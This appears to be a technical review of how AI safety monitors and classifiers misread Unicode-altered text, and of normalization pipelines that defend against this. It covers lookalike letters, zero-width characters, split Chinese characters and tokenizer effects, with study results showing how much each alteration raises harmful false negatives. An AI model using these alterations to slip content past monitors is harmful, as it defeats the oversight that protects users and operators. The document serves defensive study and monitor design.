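| Convert invoice to upper case | INVOICE | İNVOİCE |

In Java and .NET, the standard methods for changing case follow the current locale unless the programmer specifies another. Suppose a monitor converts each message to lower case and searches for "invoice". This works on a machine set to English, but on a server set to Turkish the same code turns "INVOICE" into "ınvoıce", with dotless i's, and finds no match.

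A security comparison should give the same result on every machine. For English terms, commands and file types, the monitor can use default case folding, which doesn't depend on the server's settings.

That fixed rule can fail for Turkish words. The Turkish word for heat, "ısı", is "ISI" in capitals. Default folding turns "ISI" into "isi" but leaves "ısı" unchanged, so the two don't match. A monitor with a Turkish word list should apply Turkish rules to those entries when the message is in Turkish. If it can't identify the language, it can compare the text under both sets of rules.

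The right rule for handling letter case sometimes depends on a system the monitor can't inspect. The Unicode Consortium notes that one mail server may treat mark@macchiato.com and Mark@macchiato.com as the same address while another doesn't, and software can't determine which rule a server follows. A monitor that blocks one spelling therefore can't determine whether it should also block the other.

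### Evaluations on local formats

There is little direct evidence about safety monitors. The recent evaluations described here cover arithmetic, answer checking and detecting personal data. None reports how often a monitor changes its decision when only the number or date format changes.

Personal-data detectors are the closest example, because many services use them to redact text. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) notes that email addresses have the same format everywhere, while national identity, health and driver's licence numbers vary by country. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) presents a detector for 42 types of personal data and also cites local formats as a reason the task is hard. It reports that its detector scored best of five systems on the SPY benchmark, but SPY is in English, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector handles local formats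 elsewhere.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. The patterns behind the records included national identity numbers with valid check digits and birth dates in seven non-Gregorian calendars. The main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real items a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Microsoft's Presidio, which relies partly on regular expressions, scored 0.195, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.636. Presidio found 7 per cent of the items in the most sensitive group, and Claude found 77 per cent.

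That group includes birth dates, but also religion, health and other details with no fixed format, so the gap can't show how many items Presidio missed because of an unfamiliar date format. Vats and colleagues built a tool that changes one factor, such as the language, while keeping the personal details fixed, but they have not reported results from it.

Scores by locale also don't isolate the effect of formats. In the third phase of *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), the detector found 69 per cent of the personal information in Swedish text and 45 per cent in Vietnamese. The difference could come from the formats, the names, the language or the test data.

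Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, isolated the effect of digits and separators, though only on arithmetic. They gave language models 336 calculations and changed only how the numbers were written. With digits from 20 other scripts, the average accuracy of four large models fell by roughly 66 to 87 per cent. The same models converted such digits to ASCII with average accuracy between 77 and 92 per cent. A model used as a judge might therefore read a price written in Hindi correctly but make a mistake when adding it to another. Giving the models a table of matching digits helped most.

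Separators mattered less when the models could answer in any format, and three of the four then handled the unfamiliar styles fairly well. The models lost more accuracy when they had to reply in the style of the question. In Reddy and colleagues' statistical analysis, the odds of a correct answer were about a tenth as high with German-style separators as with American ones. A monitor mostly reads amounts and rarely has to write them, so the smaller losses are probably a better guide to how it would perform. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind today's strongest.

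Like the spending alert, an automatic answer checker extracts a number and compares it with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fault in a checker that scored a language model's answers in Greek, which uses the same separators as German. The checker wrongly rejected five of the six answers that contained a Greek thousands separator, such as "17.500". It also turned "3,5" into 35, which could make a wrong answer count as correct. The five errors were among 1,100 answers and changed the score by less than half a percentage point. Tests in English could not have revealed the fault, and the researchers found it only when they reviewed the code before using it to train a model.

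## How learned monitors read altered text

A learned monitor may still recognize "café" when its "a" is Cyrillic, because it doesn't need an exact match to a word list. But a tokenizer turns the text into a series of numbers before the monitor receives it, and two letters that look identical to a person can produce entirely different numbers.

### From characters to tokens

A tokenizer has a vocabulary, a fixed list of strings, each with an ID number. It cuts the text into strings from this list, and the model looks up a vector (a row of numbers learned in training) for each ID. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer may store whole and another may split into "dog" and "s".

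Most language models use subword tokenizers, whose vocabularies contain common words and pieces of rarer ones. Nine of the 14 tokenizers in TokSuite build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary is full. A string therefore gets its own token only if it is frequent in the collection, and even the typo "teh" can be frequent enough.

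A byte-level tokenizer does not need this search. Google's ByT5 model uses one with 259 tokens, one for each of the 256 possible bytes plus three special markers.

Altıntaş and colleagues show what happens when someone types "doctro" for "doctor".

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

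The token "doctor" occurred in many training sentences, so its vector reflects the words that often appeared near it, such as "hospital" and "patient". The tokens "doct" and "ro" occurred together far less often, and the model has to infer from them what the writer meant.

A lookalike letter breaks the word in the same way, although a person sees no error. If the first "o" in "doctor" is Cyrillic, a subword tokenizer can no longer match any vocabulary entry that begins with the Latin letters "do". It will typically take the "d" alone, then the Cyrillic letter, then whatever pieces it has for "ctor". The change is smaller for a byte-level tokenizer, because the word goes from six bytes to seven and five of them stay the same.

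| Word | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|
| doctor, all Latin | 64 6F 63 74 6F 72 |
| dоctor, first "o" Cyrillic | 64 D0 BE 63 74 6F 72 |

### What the tokens preserve

Some older tokenizers replace anything they can't build from their vocabulary with one "unknown" token. The tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model from 2018, does this to the correctly spelled Turkish word "ineğin" (the cow's) but splits the misspelling "inekin" into two ordinary pieces. The model receives none of the replaced word's letters and can only infer the word from the surrounding text.

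Most newer tokenizers keep all 256 bytes in the vocabulary as a fallback, so they can represent any character. The model receives enough information to recover the word, but in a token sequence it has rarely or never seen. A byte-level model also receives an unfamiliar sequence, but it has the advantage that its tokens for the unchanged letters stay the same.

None of these designs gives the model information about the shapes of letters. Nothing in the UTF-8 bytes for Cyrillic "о" (D0 BE) and Latin "o" (6F) indicates that the two letters look alike. A text model can learn the resemblance only from its training text, such as pages where people mixed the two scripts.

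A tokenizer can also normalize text before matching it against the vocabulary. Of the 14 tokenizers in TokSuite, one applies NFKC, two apply NFC, one applies NFD, and ten apply no normalization. With those ten, the two spellings of "café" can reach the model as different tokens. NFKC gives both spellings the same tokens and converts styled letters to plain ones, but the model can then no longer distinguish 2⁵ from 25.

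### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizers

Comparing commercial models reveals little about tokenizers because the models differ in so many other ways. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, with the same architecture, sources of training text and starting values for shared tokens. Only the tokenizers differed. They tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in English, Chinese, Persian, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that occur in real use, which gave almost 5,000 examples.

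The measure is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

relative drop = (accuracy on plain text − accuracy on altered text) ÷ accuracy on plain text

A model that correctly answers 95 per cent of the plain questions and 76 per cent of the altered ones has a relative drop of 0.20. The questions usually offer four answers, so if the same model guessed at random on the altered ones, its drop would be about 0.74.

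The tokenizer that applies NFKC belongs to the model XGLM, whose results on English questions show how much a normalization setting can do and what its limits are.

| Change to the text | Drop with XGLM's tokenizer | Drops with the other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | 0.07 | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| Circled and other enclosed letters | 0.19 | 0.57 to 0.81 |
| Lookalikes from other scripts | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
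| Upside-down letters | 0.87 | 0.42 to 0.80 |

On full-width and enclosed letters, several of the other models did little better than guessing. XGLM's tokenizer did worse than any other on upside-down letters, most of which have no NFKC mapping. It did well on lookalikes, with a drop of only 0.03. NFKC can't explain this, because it leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged, and Phi-3's tokenizer, which doesn't normalize, had the same drop. With so few questions, a drop of 0.03 may amount to a single wrong answer.

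Invisible characters caused an average drop of 0.24 in Persian and no loss in Chinese. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that the drop is larger in Persian because the language relies on such characters as well as on spaces between words. mBERT, whose tokenizer removes or replaces these characters, had a drop of only 0.09 in Persian.

The overall ranking deserves less weight than these contrasts. Averaged over all kinds of change, TokenMonster had the smallest drop, 0.17, and the other 13 tokenizers ranged from 0.22 to 0.27. When the researchers trained the Llama tokenizer's model from three different random starting points, its average drop ranged from 0.24 to 0.27, so chance in training could explain much of the order below first place. TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on plain text, so an operator who chose it for stability would start with a weaker model.

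### From typing errors to invisible changes

Early research on how to fool text classifiers mostly used visible errors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, describes two well-known programs, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, that swapped, deleted or inserted characters until a classifier changed its answer. A careful reader would have noticed many of these changes.

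In April 2021, *Fall of Giants* reported that zero-width characters could disrupt commercial text-analysis services. Two months later, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues extended the idea in *Bad Characters* to several kinds of change that people can't see, and urged developers to sanitize text before a model reads it. The paper appeared at a leading security conference in 2022 and became the standard reference on the subject.

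*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied the method to systems that check claims against evidence. It attributed the effect to the tokenizer, which turns the altered characters into unknown tokens or the wrong pieces. The changes often fell on the names and main verbs that the verdict depended on.

These studies established that the weakness existed, but a successful attack on one classifier doesn't show which part of the process failed. Later researchers compared each altered text with its original, checked that people could still read it, and varied only the tokenizer or only the position of the change. The classifiers of 2021 returned only a label or a score, but the language models studied later can also write out their interpretation of the text, which lets researchers look for where the error occurred.

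### Reading, recovering and judging

To handle an altered comment correctly, a monitor may need to register the characters that are actually there, recover the message the writer intended, and judge that message under the service's rules. With the Cyrillic "а" in "café", a monitor could fail to register the letter, register it but not recognize the word, or recognize the word and still wrongly decide that the editor doesn't need to see the comment.

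Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, examined the first two abilities with school mathematics problems. They wanted to stop candidates from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they placed invisible characters after every visible one. This breaks words into single letters and surrounds the letters with noise.

The researchers then tested the first effect, the loss of familiar tokens, by giving models clean text with every character as a separate token. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent. That of the smallest model in the family, with 0.6 billion, fell from 58.9 to 24.0 per cent. For the larger model, then, the noise caused most of the drop in accuracy on altered text.

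With one invisible character after each visible one, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without its extended reasoning mode solved 43 per cent of the problems. It sometimes wrote out a clean copy of the problem before answering, and then solved 93 per cent of the problems it copied correctly and 28 per cent of those it copied with errors. Part of that gap may be because simple problems are easier both to copy and to solve. But an instruction to remove the noise first raised the overall score to 66 per cent, and a worked example raised it to 79 per cent, so recovering the clean text does seem to help.

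A monitor can sometimes classify a message correctly without recovering the original text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, tested recovery and classification separately on Korean sentences. Their rules altered the sound, shape, script or order of the writing, or added decorative symbols. An English equivalent of a sound-based change is "krazy kat" for "crazy cat". They trained XLM-R, a multilingual classifier, to separate toxic sentences from neutral ones and measured its F1 score out of 100.

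| Training text | F1 on plain sentences | F1 on altered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Altered | 96.3 | 89.6 |

Small classifiers trained this way judged the altered sentences nearly as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, and sometimes better. GPT-4.1 was best at restoring the original wording of neutral sentences. The model that restores text best is therefore not necessarily the best judge of it, and a classifier can learn to flag a disguised insult without being able to write out the original. But the same rules produced both the training and test sentences, so the 89.6 doesn't show how the classifier would handle a disguise that the rules leave out.

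### A test with matched originals

The most detailed test of learned monitors on altered characters is *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), in which 12 language models moderated Chinese comments. The models came from six families, two from each, and included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The researchers altered the characters in two ways, which they illustrate with a harmless word.

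| Version | Characters | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Original, "add" | 加 | U+52A0 |
| Split into its components | 力口 | U+529B U+53E3 |
| Components from another script | カロ | U+30AB U+30ED |

The last version consists of two Japanese katakana letters that resemble the Chinese components. Normalization doesn't turn either altered version back into 加, because Unicode doesn't treat a Chinese character as equivalent to its parts.

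The 980 comments came from three existing collections. Each had one of four labels: hostile (towards a group), abusive (in other ways), benign, or dependent on missing context. The first two count as harmful. The researchers also marked the words in each comment that were critical to its label, such as an insult or the group it targets. They then altered only those words, only the words around them, or both.

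The same model judged each altered comment and its original with the same instructions and in the same form, as text or as an image. Across all 176,916 pairs, the rate of harmful false negatives was 6.1 percentage points higher for altered comments, and the rate of harmful false positives was 4.7 points higher. Of the decisions that were correct on the original comment, 75.7 per cent were still correct on the altered one.

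| What changed | Fall in accuracy, in points | Correct decisions that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Label-critical words | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| The words around them | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
| All pairs together | 5.0 | 75.7% |

Altering the critical words reduced accuracy more than altering the surrounding text. This gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the number of altered characters, so that number doesn't explain it. But the verdict often changed even when the critical words were intact. When both the critical words and the surrounding text were altered, harmful false negatives rose by 12.5 points.

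The models lost almost a quarter of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by only five points because they also corrected some of their earlier mistakes. In every 1,000 pairs, they judged about 503 originals correctly. After the change, they got about 122 of these wrong, but got about 72 others right that they had previously got wrong. Decisions therefore changed more often than the five-point fall suggests, though the loss of a quarter overstates the net damage. Some of the movement in both directions probably comes from borderline comments on which a model's verdict is unstable anyway.

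The altered characters also caused more false positives, so a model can flag a harmless comment because of an unusual spelling. Wang and colleagues warn against treating odd-looking text as a sign of harm, since dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are all common in honest writing.

### Text, images and warnings

A picture of a comment preserves the shapes of the characters, which tokens leave out. To test whether this helps, Wang and colleagues gave all 12 models the comments as text, and also gave pictures of them to the 10 models that accept images. They also tried a second set of instructions, which warned that the writing might be disguised and added that a disguise is not in itself a violation. The table shows the average share of correct decisions that stayed correct when the comments were disguised, measured on a balanced subset of 157 comments.

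| Form and instructions | Split characters | Characters from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text, with a warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Image | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image, with a warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The models did worse on the katakana versions than on the split characters when the input was text, but better when it was an image. This fits the fact that katakana letters look like the components they replace but have unrelated tokens. The models also did worse on split characters in images than in text, so converting text to images isn't a general remedy.

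The warning helped by only 1.0 to 1.5 points on average, and its effect varied between models. When the researchers replaced characters throughout the text with forms from other scripts, the warning raised the share that survived from 66.7 to 76.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, but lowered it from 62.8 to 58.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Each model also had to transcribe the visible text, write down the intended message and then choose a label. The researchers recorded the first step at which each answer went wrong. They allowed for small differences in wording, and the share of errors at each step depends on how much they allowed.

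| First error | Share at the main setting | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24.8% | 16.7% to 33.8% |
| Recovery | 12.0% | 9.6% to 14.6% |
| Judgment | 32.8% | 26.5% to 38.9% |
| No error | 30.4% | 25.1% to 34.8% |

The altered characters account for only part of the large share of errors in judgment, because the models had already mislabelled about half of the original comments. The models labelled about 45 per cent of the altered comments correctly, but only 30 per cent of their answers were free of errors throughout, so in roughly 15 per cent of cases they reached the correct label after a faulty transcription or recovery. A model may count as having misread the text if it silently corrects the spelling instead of copying it.

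### How far the results reach

The comparison is fair only if people can still read the altered characters. Two annotators saw 572 altered forms without any context and named the original character in 99.13 per cent of their 1,144 answers. They were right every time on forms from other scripts and 99.08 per cent of the time on split characters. Those rates imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms came from other scripts, so the perfect score comes from a small sample. The annotators identified single characters, so their scores don't show how quickly or accurately a human moderator would judge a whole comment in this style.

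The labels are less reliable. Two annotators independently labelled all 980 comments, and their agreement was 0.333 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers later settled the differences using written guidelines, but many comments evidently have no obvious label. On the original comments, the models matched the final label for 89 per cent of the benign ones, 30 per cent of the abusive ones and 6 per cent of those that depended on context.

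Doubtful labels affect the accuracy figures and the counts of false negatives and false positives more than they affect the basic finding. Each altered comment has the same label as its original, so a wrong label can't by itself make a model's verdict change, but it can make a corrected verdict count as a new error.

The test covers single comments in Chinese. It leaves out emoji, handwriting, screenshots and longer conversations. The researchers kept only alterations in which they could still recognize the original character by eye. The size of the effect may be quite different in other languages, where models have seen more or less text.

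### Do more capable models remove the problem?

Models trained on more text have seen more misspellings, styled letters and mixed scripts, so there is some reason to expect them to read altered text better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chat models often recognize a lookalike and replace it with the ordinary character. It also reports a variant of the digit 7 that people could read easily but most of the models couldn't identify.

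SinoGlyphBench allows a comparison within each family. The table gives results for the hardest text condition, in which both the critical words and the surrounding text contain characters from other scripts, and there is no warning. Each percentage is again the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the text was altered.

| Family | Smaller or lighter model | Larger or more powerful model |
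|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.5 Flash: 85.4% | 3.1 Pro Preview: 91.5% |
| Qwen | Qwen3-VL-32B: 68.8% | Qwen3.6-Plus: 76.9% |
| GPT | GPT-5.4 mini: 48.0% | GPT-5.5: 66.7% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash: 63.3% | V4 Pro: 66.7% |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 60.6% | Sonnet 4.6: 62.8% |
| Intern | S2 Preview: 66.3% | S1-Pro: 43.3% |

In five of the six families, the more powerful model kept more of its correct decisions. The gaps for DeepSeek and Claude amount to only a few comments, because each model started with about 100 correct decisions. The exception was the Intern family, where S2 Preview, with 35 billion parameters, kept more than S1-Pro, with a trillion, though S2 Preview belongs to a newer generation. Results also differed widely between families. The lighter Gemini model did much better than GPT-5.5, so general ability doesn't predict the result well.

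Size alone had a limited effect in TokSuite too. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with the Llama tokenizer at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, and the average drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. They conclude that tokenizer design matters more than model size. That fits the results for styled letters, where the drop stayed close to 0.6 at every size. It fits less well for typing errors and similar noise in English, where the drop shrank from 0.20 to 0.09. Larger models apparently learn to cope with common errors but improve much less on rarely used characters.

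None of the models in these studies is among today's strongest, and TokSuite didn't let its models reason before answering. The best result in the table, 91.5 per cent, suggests that this kind of change could cause a current model to make very few wrong decisions. The evidence suggests that capable models reduce the problem, but it can't show that they have removed it.

Many monitors will be small classifiers, because a service that checks every message has good reason to keep costs down, and small classifiers are still vulnerable to altered characters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text based on RoBERTa, a model from 2019. The detector handled paraphrased text well but missed a large minority of the texts when they contained enough lookalike letters.

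Progress in models can even widen the gap between a monitor and its downstream reader. In Zhuo and colleagues' mathematics test, a DeepSeek reasoning model and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this time with its reasoning mode on, did about equally well on clean text.

| Invisible characters after each visible one | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| One | 88.5% | 57.5% |
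| Three | 70.6% | 2.2% |

If Qwen3 had monitored messages meant for DeepSeek, DeepSeek could still have acted on most of the heavily altered ones, while Qwen3 could have made sense of almost none. An operator who compared the two models on ordinary text would have thought them interchangeable.

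## Cleaning text before a monitor reads it

If a small monitor can't read altered text as well as the downstream reader does, the operator can clean the text before the monitor reads it. Software can join separated accents to their letters, delete invisible characters and replace lookalike characters, without any change to the monitor. But cleaning can also erase a real difference between two words, so a careful design keeps several versions of each message and uses each for a different purpose.

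### A pipeline in seven steps

1. Decode the bytes strictly.
2. Keep the original text.
3. Make a normalized copy in NFC.
4. Make a comparison copy, without invisible characters and with lookalikes replaced.
5. Record what changed.
6. Run the monitor.
7. Pass on the original or the normalized copy, but not the comparison copy.

Strict decoding catches bytes that two programs might read differently. Suppose an old program sends "café" in Latin-1, as the bytes 63 61 66 E9, but labels the message as UTF-8. The last byte is not valid UTF-8. A lenient decoder may drop it and give the monitor "caf", while a downstream program that decodes the message as Latin-1 displays "café". A strict decoder reports an error or substitutes the replacement character, U+FFFD. But this also means that some legitimate messages from old software will be rejected or arrive with a replacement character in them.

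The decoder should also undo escapes, such as the `&#233;` that a web page may use for "é", but only if the downstream reader will undo them too.

The original text shows a reviewer exactly what the writer sent. The operator also needs it for appeals and for rechecking old messages when the lookalike-character data changes. But it may contain personal data that the monitor is supposed to redact, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

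The normalized copy encodes both spellings of "é" the same way and does little damage, since NFC only replaces text with its canonical equivalent. Some scripts need more than NFC. *grapheme-kit* (2026), a toolkit for Tamil and Sinhala, applies NFC and then rules for each language, such as one that puts misordered Tamil vowel signs in the right order.

The comparison copy exposes more disguised text but also damages more of the original. Suppose a comment reads "The café has 10² seats", where the "a" in "café" is Cyrillic, a zero-width space follows the "f", and the accent is a separate character.

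| Version | "café" in code points | Number of seats |
|---|---|---|
| Original | U+0063 U+0430 U+0066 U+200B U+0065 U+0301 | 10² |
| Normalized copy | U+0063 U+0430 U+0066 U+200B U+00E9 | 10² |
| Comparison copy | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | 102 |

The program made the comparison copy by deleting the zero-width space, replacing the Cyrillic letter and applying NFKC. This is the only copy that matches the newspaper's entry for "café", but it is also the only one with the wrong number of seats.

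A record of the changes keeps evidence that cleaning would otherwise destroy. For this comment, it would list one Cyrillic letter inside a Latin word and one zero-width space, with their positions. A reviewer can then see why the monitor matched a word that isn't in the stored text, and a redaction program can find the right characters in the original. Treating every entry as suspicious does harm, because some languages need the characters the record lists.

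A learned monitor can read the normalized copy of every message, and also the comparison copy when the two differ. The service flags the message if the monitor flags either copy. This protects against mistakes in the cleaning, but it requires a second run for some messages and adds another chance of a false alarm.

At the last step, the operator should know exactly how the outgoing text relates to the text the monitor checked. The normalized copy is canonically equivalent to the original, so the service can send either one to the reader. If a later program changes the text in any other way, the monitor has to check the changed version instead.

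### Soft and hard normalization

*Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) also separates a text for readers from a text for comparison. The project prepared 983,004 scanned volumes from Harvard's library, in about 250 languages, for study by computer. The software that had turned the scans into text was inconsistent about accents, spaces, quotation marks and invisible characters, so the project normalizes the text at two strengths.

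| | Soft normalization | Hard normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of characters | NFC | NFKC |
| Zero-width spaces | Deleted | Deleted |
| Curly quotation marks | Unchanged | Changed to straight ones |
| Line breaks | Unchanged | Removed, so the text becomes one line |
| Use | All the text that the project publishes | Internal comparison only |

The pipeline uses hard normalization to find pages scanned twice, spot repeated passages and rejoin words hyphenated across two lines. It computes the hard-normalized text when needed and never stores it or shows it to a reader.

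A lossy copy works for comparison because both sides lose the same details. If two scans of a page differ only in their quotation marks and line breaks, hard normalization makes them match. But it would also put all the verses of a poem on one line, and nobody could restore the poem from that version. A monitor's comparison copy is likewise poorly suited to reading and can't be used to recover the original text.

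Even soft normalization suits scanned books better than messages. Lowry-Duda and colleagues delete zero-width spaces because scanning software inserts them unpredictably. Someone typing in Khmer may insert them on purpose, so a chat service should delete them only in its comparison copy. The library project also keeps the unmodified text available in an earlier release, a safeguard that a monitor's operator could imitate.

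Speed is no obstacle to any of this. Soft normalization took about 0.17 seconds per volume on an ordinary processor core.

### How many lookalikes to replace

The comparison copy needs a table of lookalike characters, and a longer table isn't always better. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested cleaning with nine detectors of AI-written English text. They compared the 1,861 UTS #39 entries that map to an ASCII character with their own table of only 47, nearly all Cyrillic and Greek. The altered texts came from two public collections, RAID and DetectRL.

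| Table | Lookalikes restored in RAID | Lookalikes restored in DetectRL | Unaltered RAID texts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 47 entries | 99.3% | 61.8% | 2.8% |
| UTS #39, 1,861 entries | 99.9% | 98.0% | 15.3% |

The long table changed five times as many ordinary texts in RAID as the short table did. Four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human writing after cleaning with the long table, and none did with the short one. Part of the damage comes from entries that merge ordinary characters, such as the one that turns a capital "I" into a small "l".

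The short table did so well on RAID partly because it covers most of the characters that RAID's alterations use. On DetectRL it missed more than a third of the substitutions. It also lacks one Cyrillic letter in RAID that looks like a capital I, which helps explain why cleaning restored only 31 per cent of RAID's texts with lookalikes exactly. Shill and Nandi recommend a table that matches the alterations an operator expects, but operators can't always predict them.

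The two tables may suit different monitors. Merged characters do little harm to a pattern-based monitor that compares skeletons, because it converts its word list too. A learned monitor has no word list to convert, so if the long table turns "Invoice" into "lnvoice", the monitor receives a string it has rarely seen in training. It probably does better with the shorter table.

Invisible characters are easier to clean up. Shill and Nandi set each detector to flag about 1 per cent of human texts, then inserted zero-width characters into them. One detector, which measures how predictable the words are, flagged 98 per cent of the altered human texts as AI-written. After the texts were cleaned, it flagged 1 per cent again. Cleaning restored, byte for byte, 97 per cent of the human and AI-written documents with zero-width characters. All of this text was English, which rarely needs such characters.

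### Convert, reject or flag

When a message contains an unusual character, an operator can convert the character in the comparison copy, reject the message, or flag the message for closer reading.

Conversion is the best choice when honest writers often use the character and its ordinary equivalent is clear, as with full-width letters. A Japanese customer who types "ＣＡＦÉ" on a full-width keyboard doesn't have to do anything, and no reviewer has to look at the message. The monitor evaluates the words regardless of their style. If the operator delivers the original message, a mistaken conversion can cause a wrong verdict but can't corrupt what the recipient sees. Conversion works less well for characters with more than one plausible equivalent, such as the long s.

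Rejection is easiest to justify when a character has no legitimate use and the sender can correct the mistake. RFC Editor's *RFC 9839*, an internet specification from August 2025, advises designers of data formats against accepting every Unicode code point in text fields. It defines subsets that leave out some or all of the problematic code points, which include noncharacters. If a program sends a noncharacter in a customer's name, its developer can see the error message and fix the program. Converting the character would hide the fault, and a second program might convert it differently. Once a service has rejected the text, no downstream reader can misinterpret it. The subsets do allow the Cyrillic "а", and a comment section that rejected it would shut out everyone who writes in Russian.

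Flagging makes sense when the right reading depends on context and a mistake would be serious. If the amount on an invoice mixes Bengali and Oriya digits, a reviewer can call the supplier to confirm it. Flagging also leaves the message intact and lets an honest writer's text through after a short delay.

Flagging every message that a table changes takes reviewers' time. If messages contained as many convertible characters as the ordinary texts in RAID, a service that received 10,000 messages a day would send reviewers 280 with the short table and 1,530 with the UTS #39 table. RAID's texts are longer than most messages, so the real numbers would probably be lower, but the UTS #39 table would still create much more work.

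One service can use all three policies, for example by rejecting noncharacters everywhere, converting full-width letters in comments and flagging mixed digits in payments. In free text, conversion is the safer default, because rejection would block harmless messages and flagging would fill the review queue with them.

### Cleaning for a harm monitor

Most of the evidence on cleaning comes from detectors of AI-written text, but one recent test used a harm monitor. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a small Polish classifier to decide separately whether each prompt involves hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. They then altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the monitor's decisions changed.

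The cleaning software replaces Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes, closes gaps inside words, shortens runs of repeated letters, and turns digits that stand for letters back into letters. It doesn't change web addresses, email addresses or actual numbers.

| Alteration | Decisions changed without cleaning | Decisions changed with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits in place of letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
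| Spaces inside words | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several alterations together | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Cleaning removed about two-thirds of the changes and, on average, recovered a similar share of the lost accuracy. The monitor's F1 score, averaged over the five categories, was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts, 0.405 on the altered ones and 0.473 after cleaning.

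Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing accents, because software can't do so reliably and the monitor already performed well without them. Combined alterations were the hardest to reverse.

The researchers point out that the test is partly circular, because their software reverses alterations they made themselves. The monitor had also seen lookalikes, digits in place of letters and missing accents during training, so cleaning might have changed more of the decisions of a monitor without that training. Since all 520 prompts are harmful, the test can't show whether cleaning makes the monitor flag more harmless messages. An operator would need to run the same comparison on ordinary messages before relying on cleaning.

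### Normalizing the training text

A team that trains its own monitor has to decide whether to clean the training text and whether to clean the text the monitor checks. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the two decisions separately. Its system detects AI-written English text rather than harmful content, but the result bears on any classifier that learns from altered examples.

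The researchers trained detectors on either raw or normalized text, then ran each detector on both kinds. They repeated the comparison with 30 handcrafted measurements, such as average word length, and submitted all eight combinations to RAID's hidden test, which has 672,000 texts with unpublished labels. The handcrafted measurements made the results worse.

The table shows the four combinations without the extra measurements. The percentages are the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught when set to flag 1 per cent of human-written ones.

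| Training text | Checked text | Unaltered AI texts caught | All AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 95.28% | 79.48% |
| Raw | Raw | 97.17% | 93.78% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 95.44% | 94.52% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.98% | 96.57% |

The detector did best when it was trained on raw text and then checked normalized text. Normalizing the training set removed the examples that would have taught the detector to handle altered text. RAID contains many versions of the same text, one unaltered and the others altered in different ways. Normalization turns the versions with lookalike characters, zero-width spaces or extra spaces back into the unaltered text, and deduplication software then discards them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained.

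Almost the whole difference came from lookalikes and zero-width spaces.

| Training text | Checked text | Lookalikes: AI texts caught | Zero-width spaces: AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Raw | Raw | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.98% | 96.98% |

The rise from 11.05 and 1.12 per cent to 96.98 per cent is therefore the combined effect of two changes. Raw training accounts for most of the rise only because it comes first in the table. For the detector trained on normalized text, normalizing the checked text alone raised the overall rate from 79.48 to 94.52 per cent. Each change adds much less once the other is in place.

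Normalizing the checked text did not improve results for any of the other ten categories in the test, which include paraphrases and misspellings. Nine of them lost between 0.09 and 0.24 percentage points. Normalization made practically no difference on two other collections without Unicode alterations.

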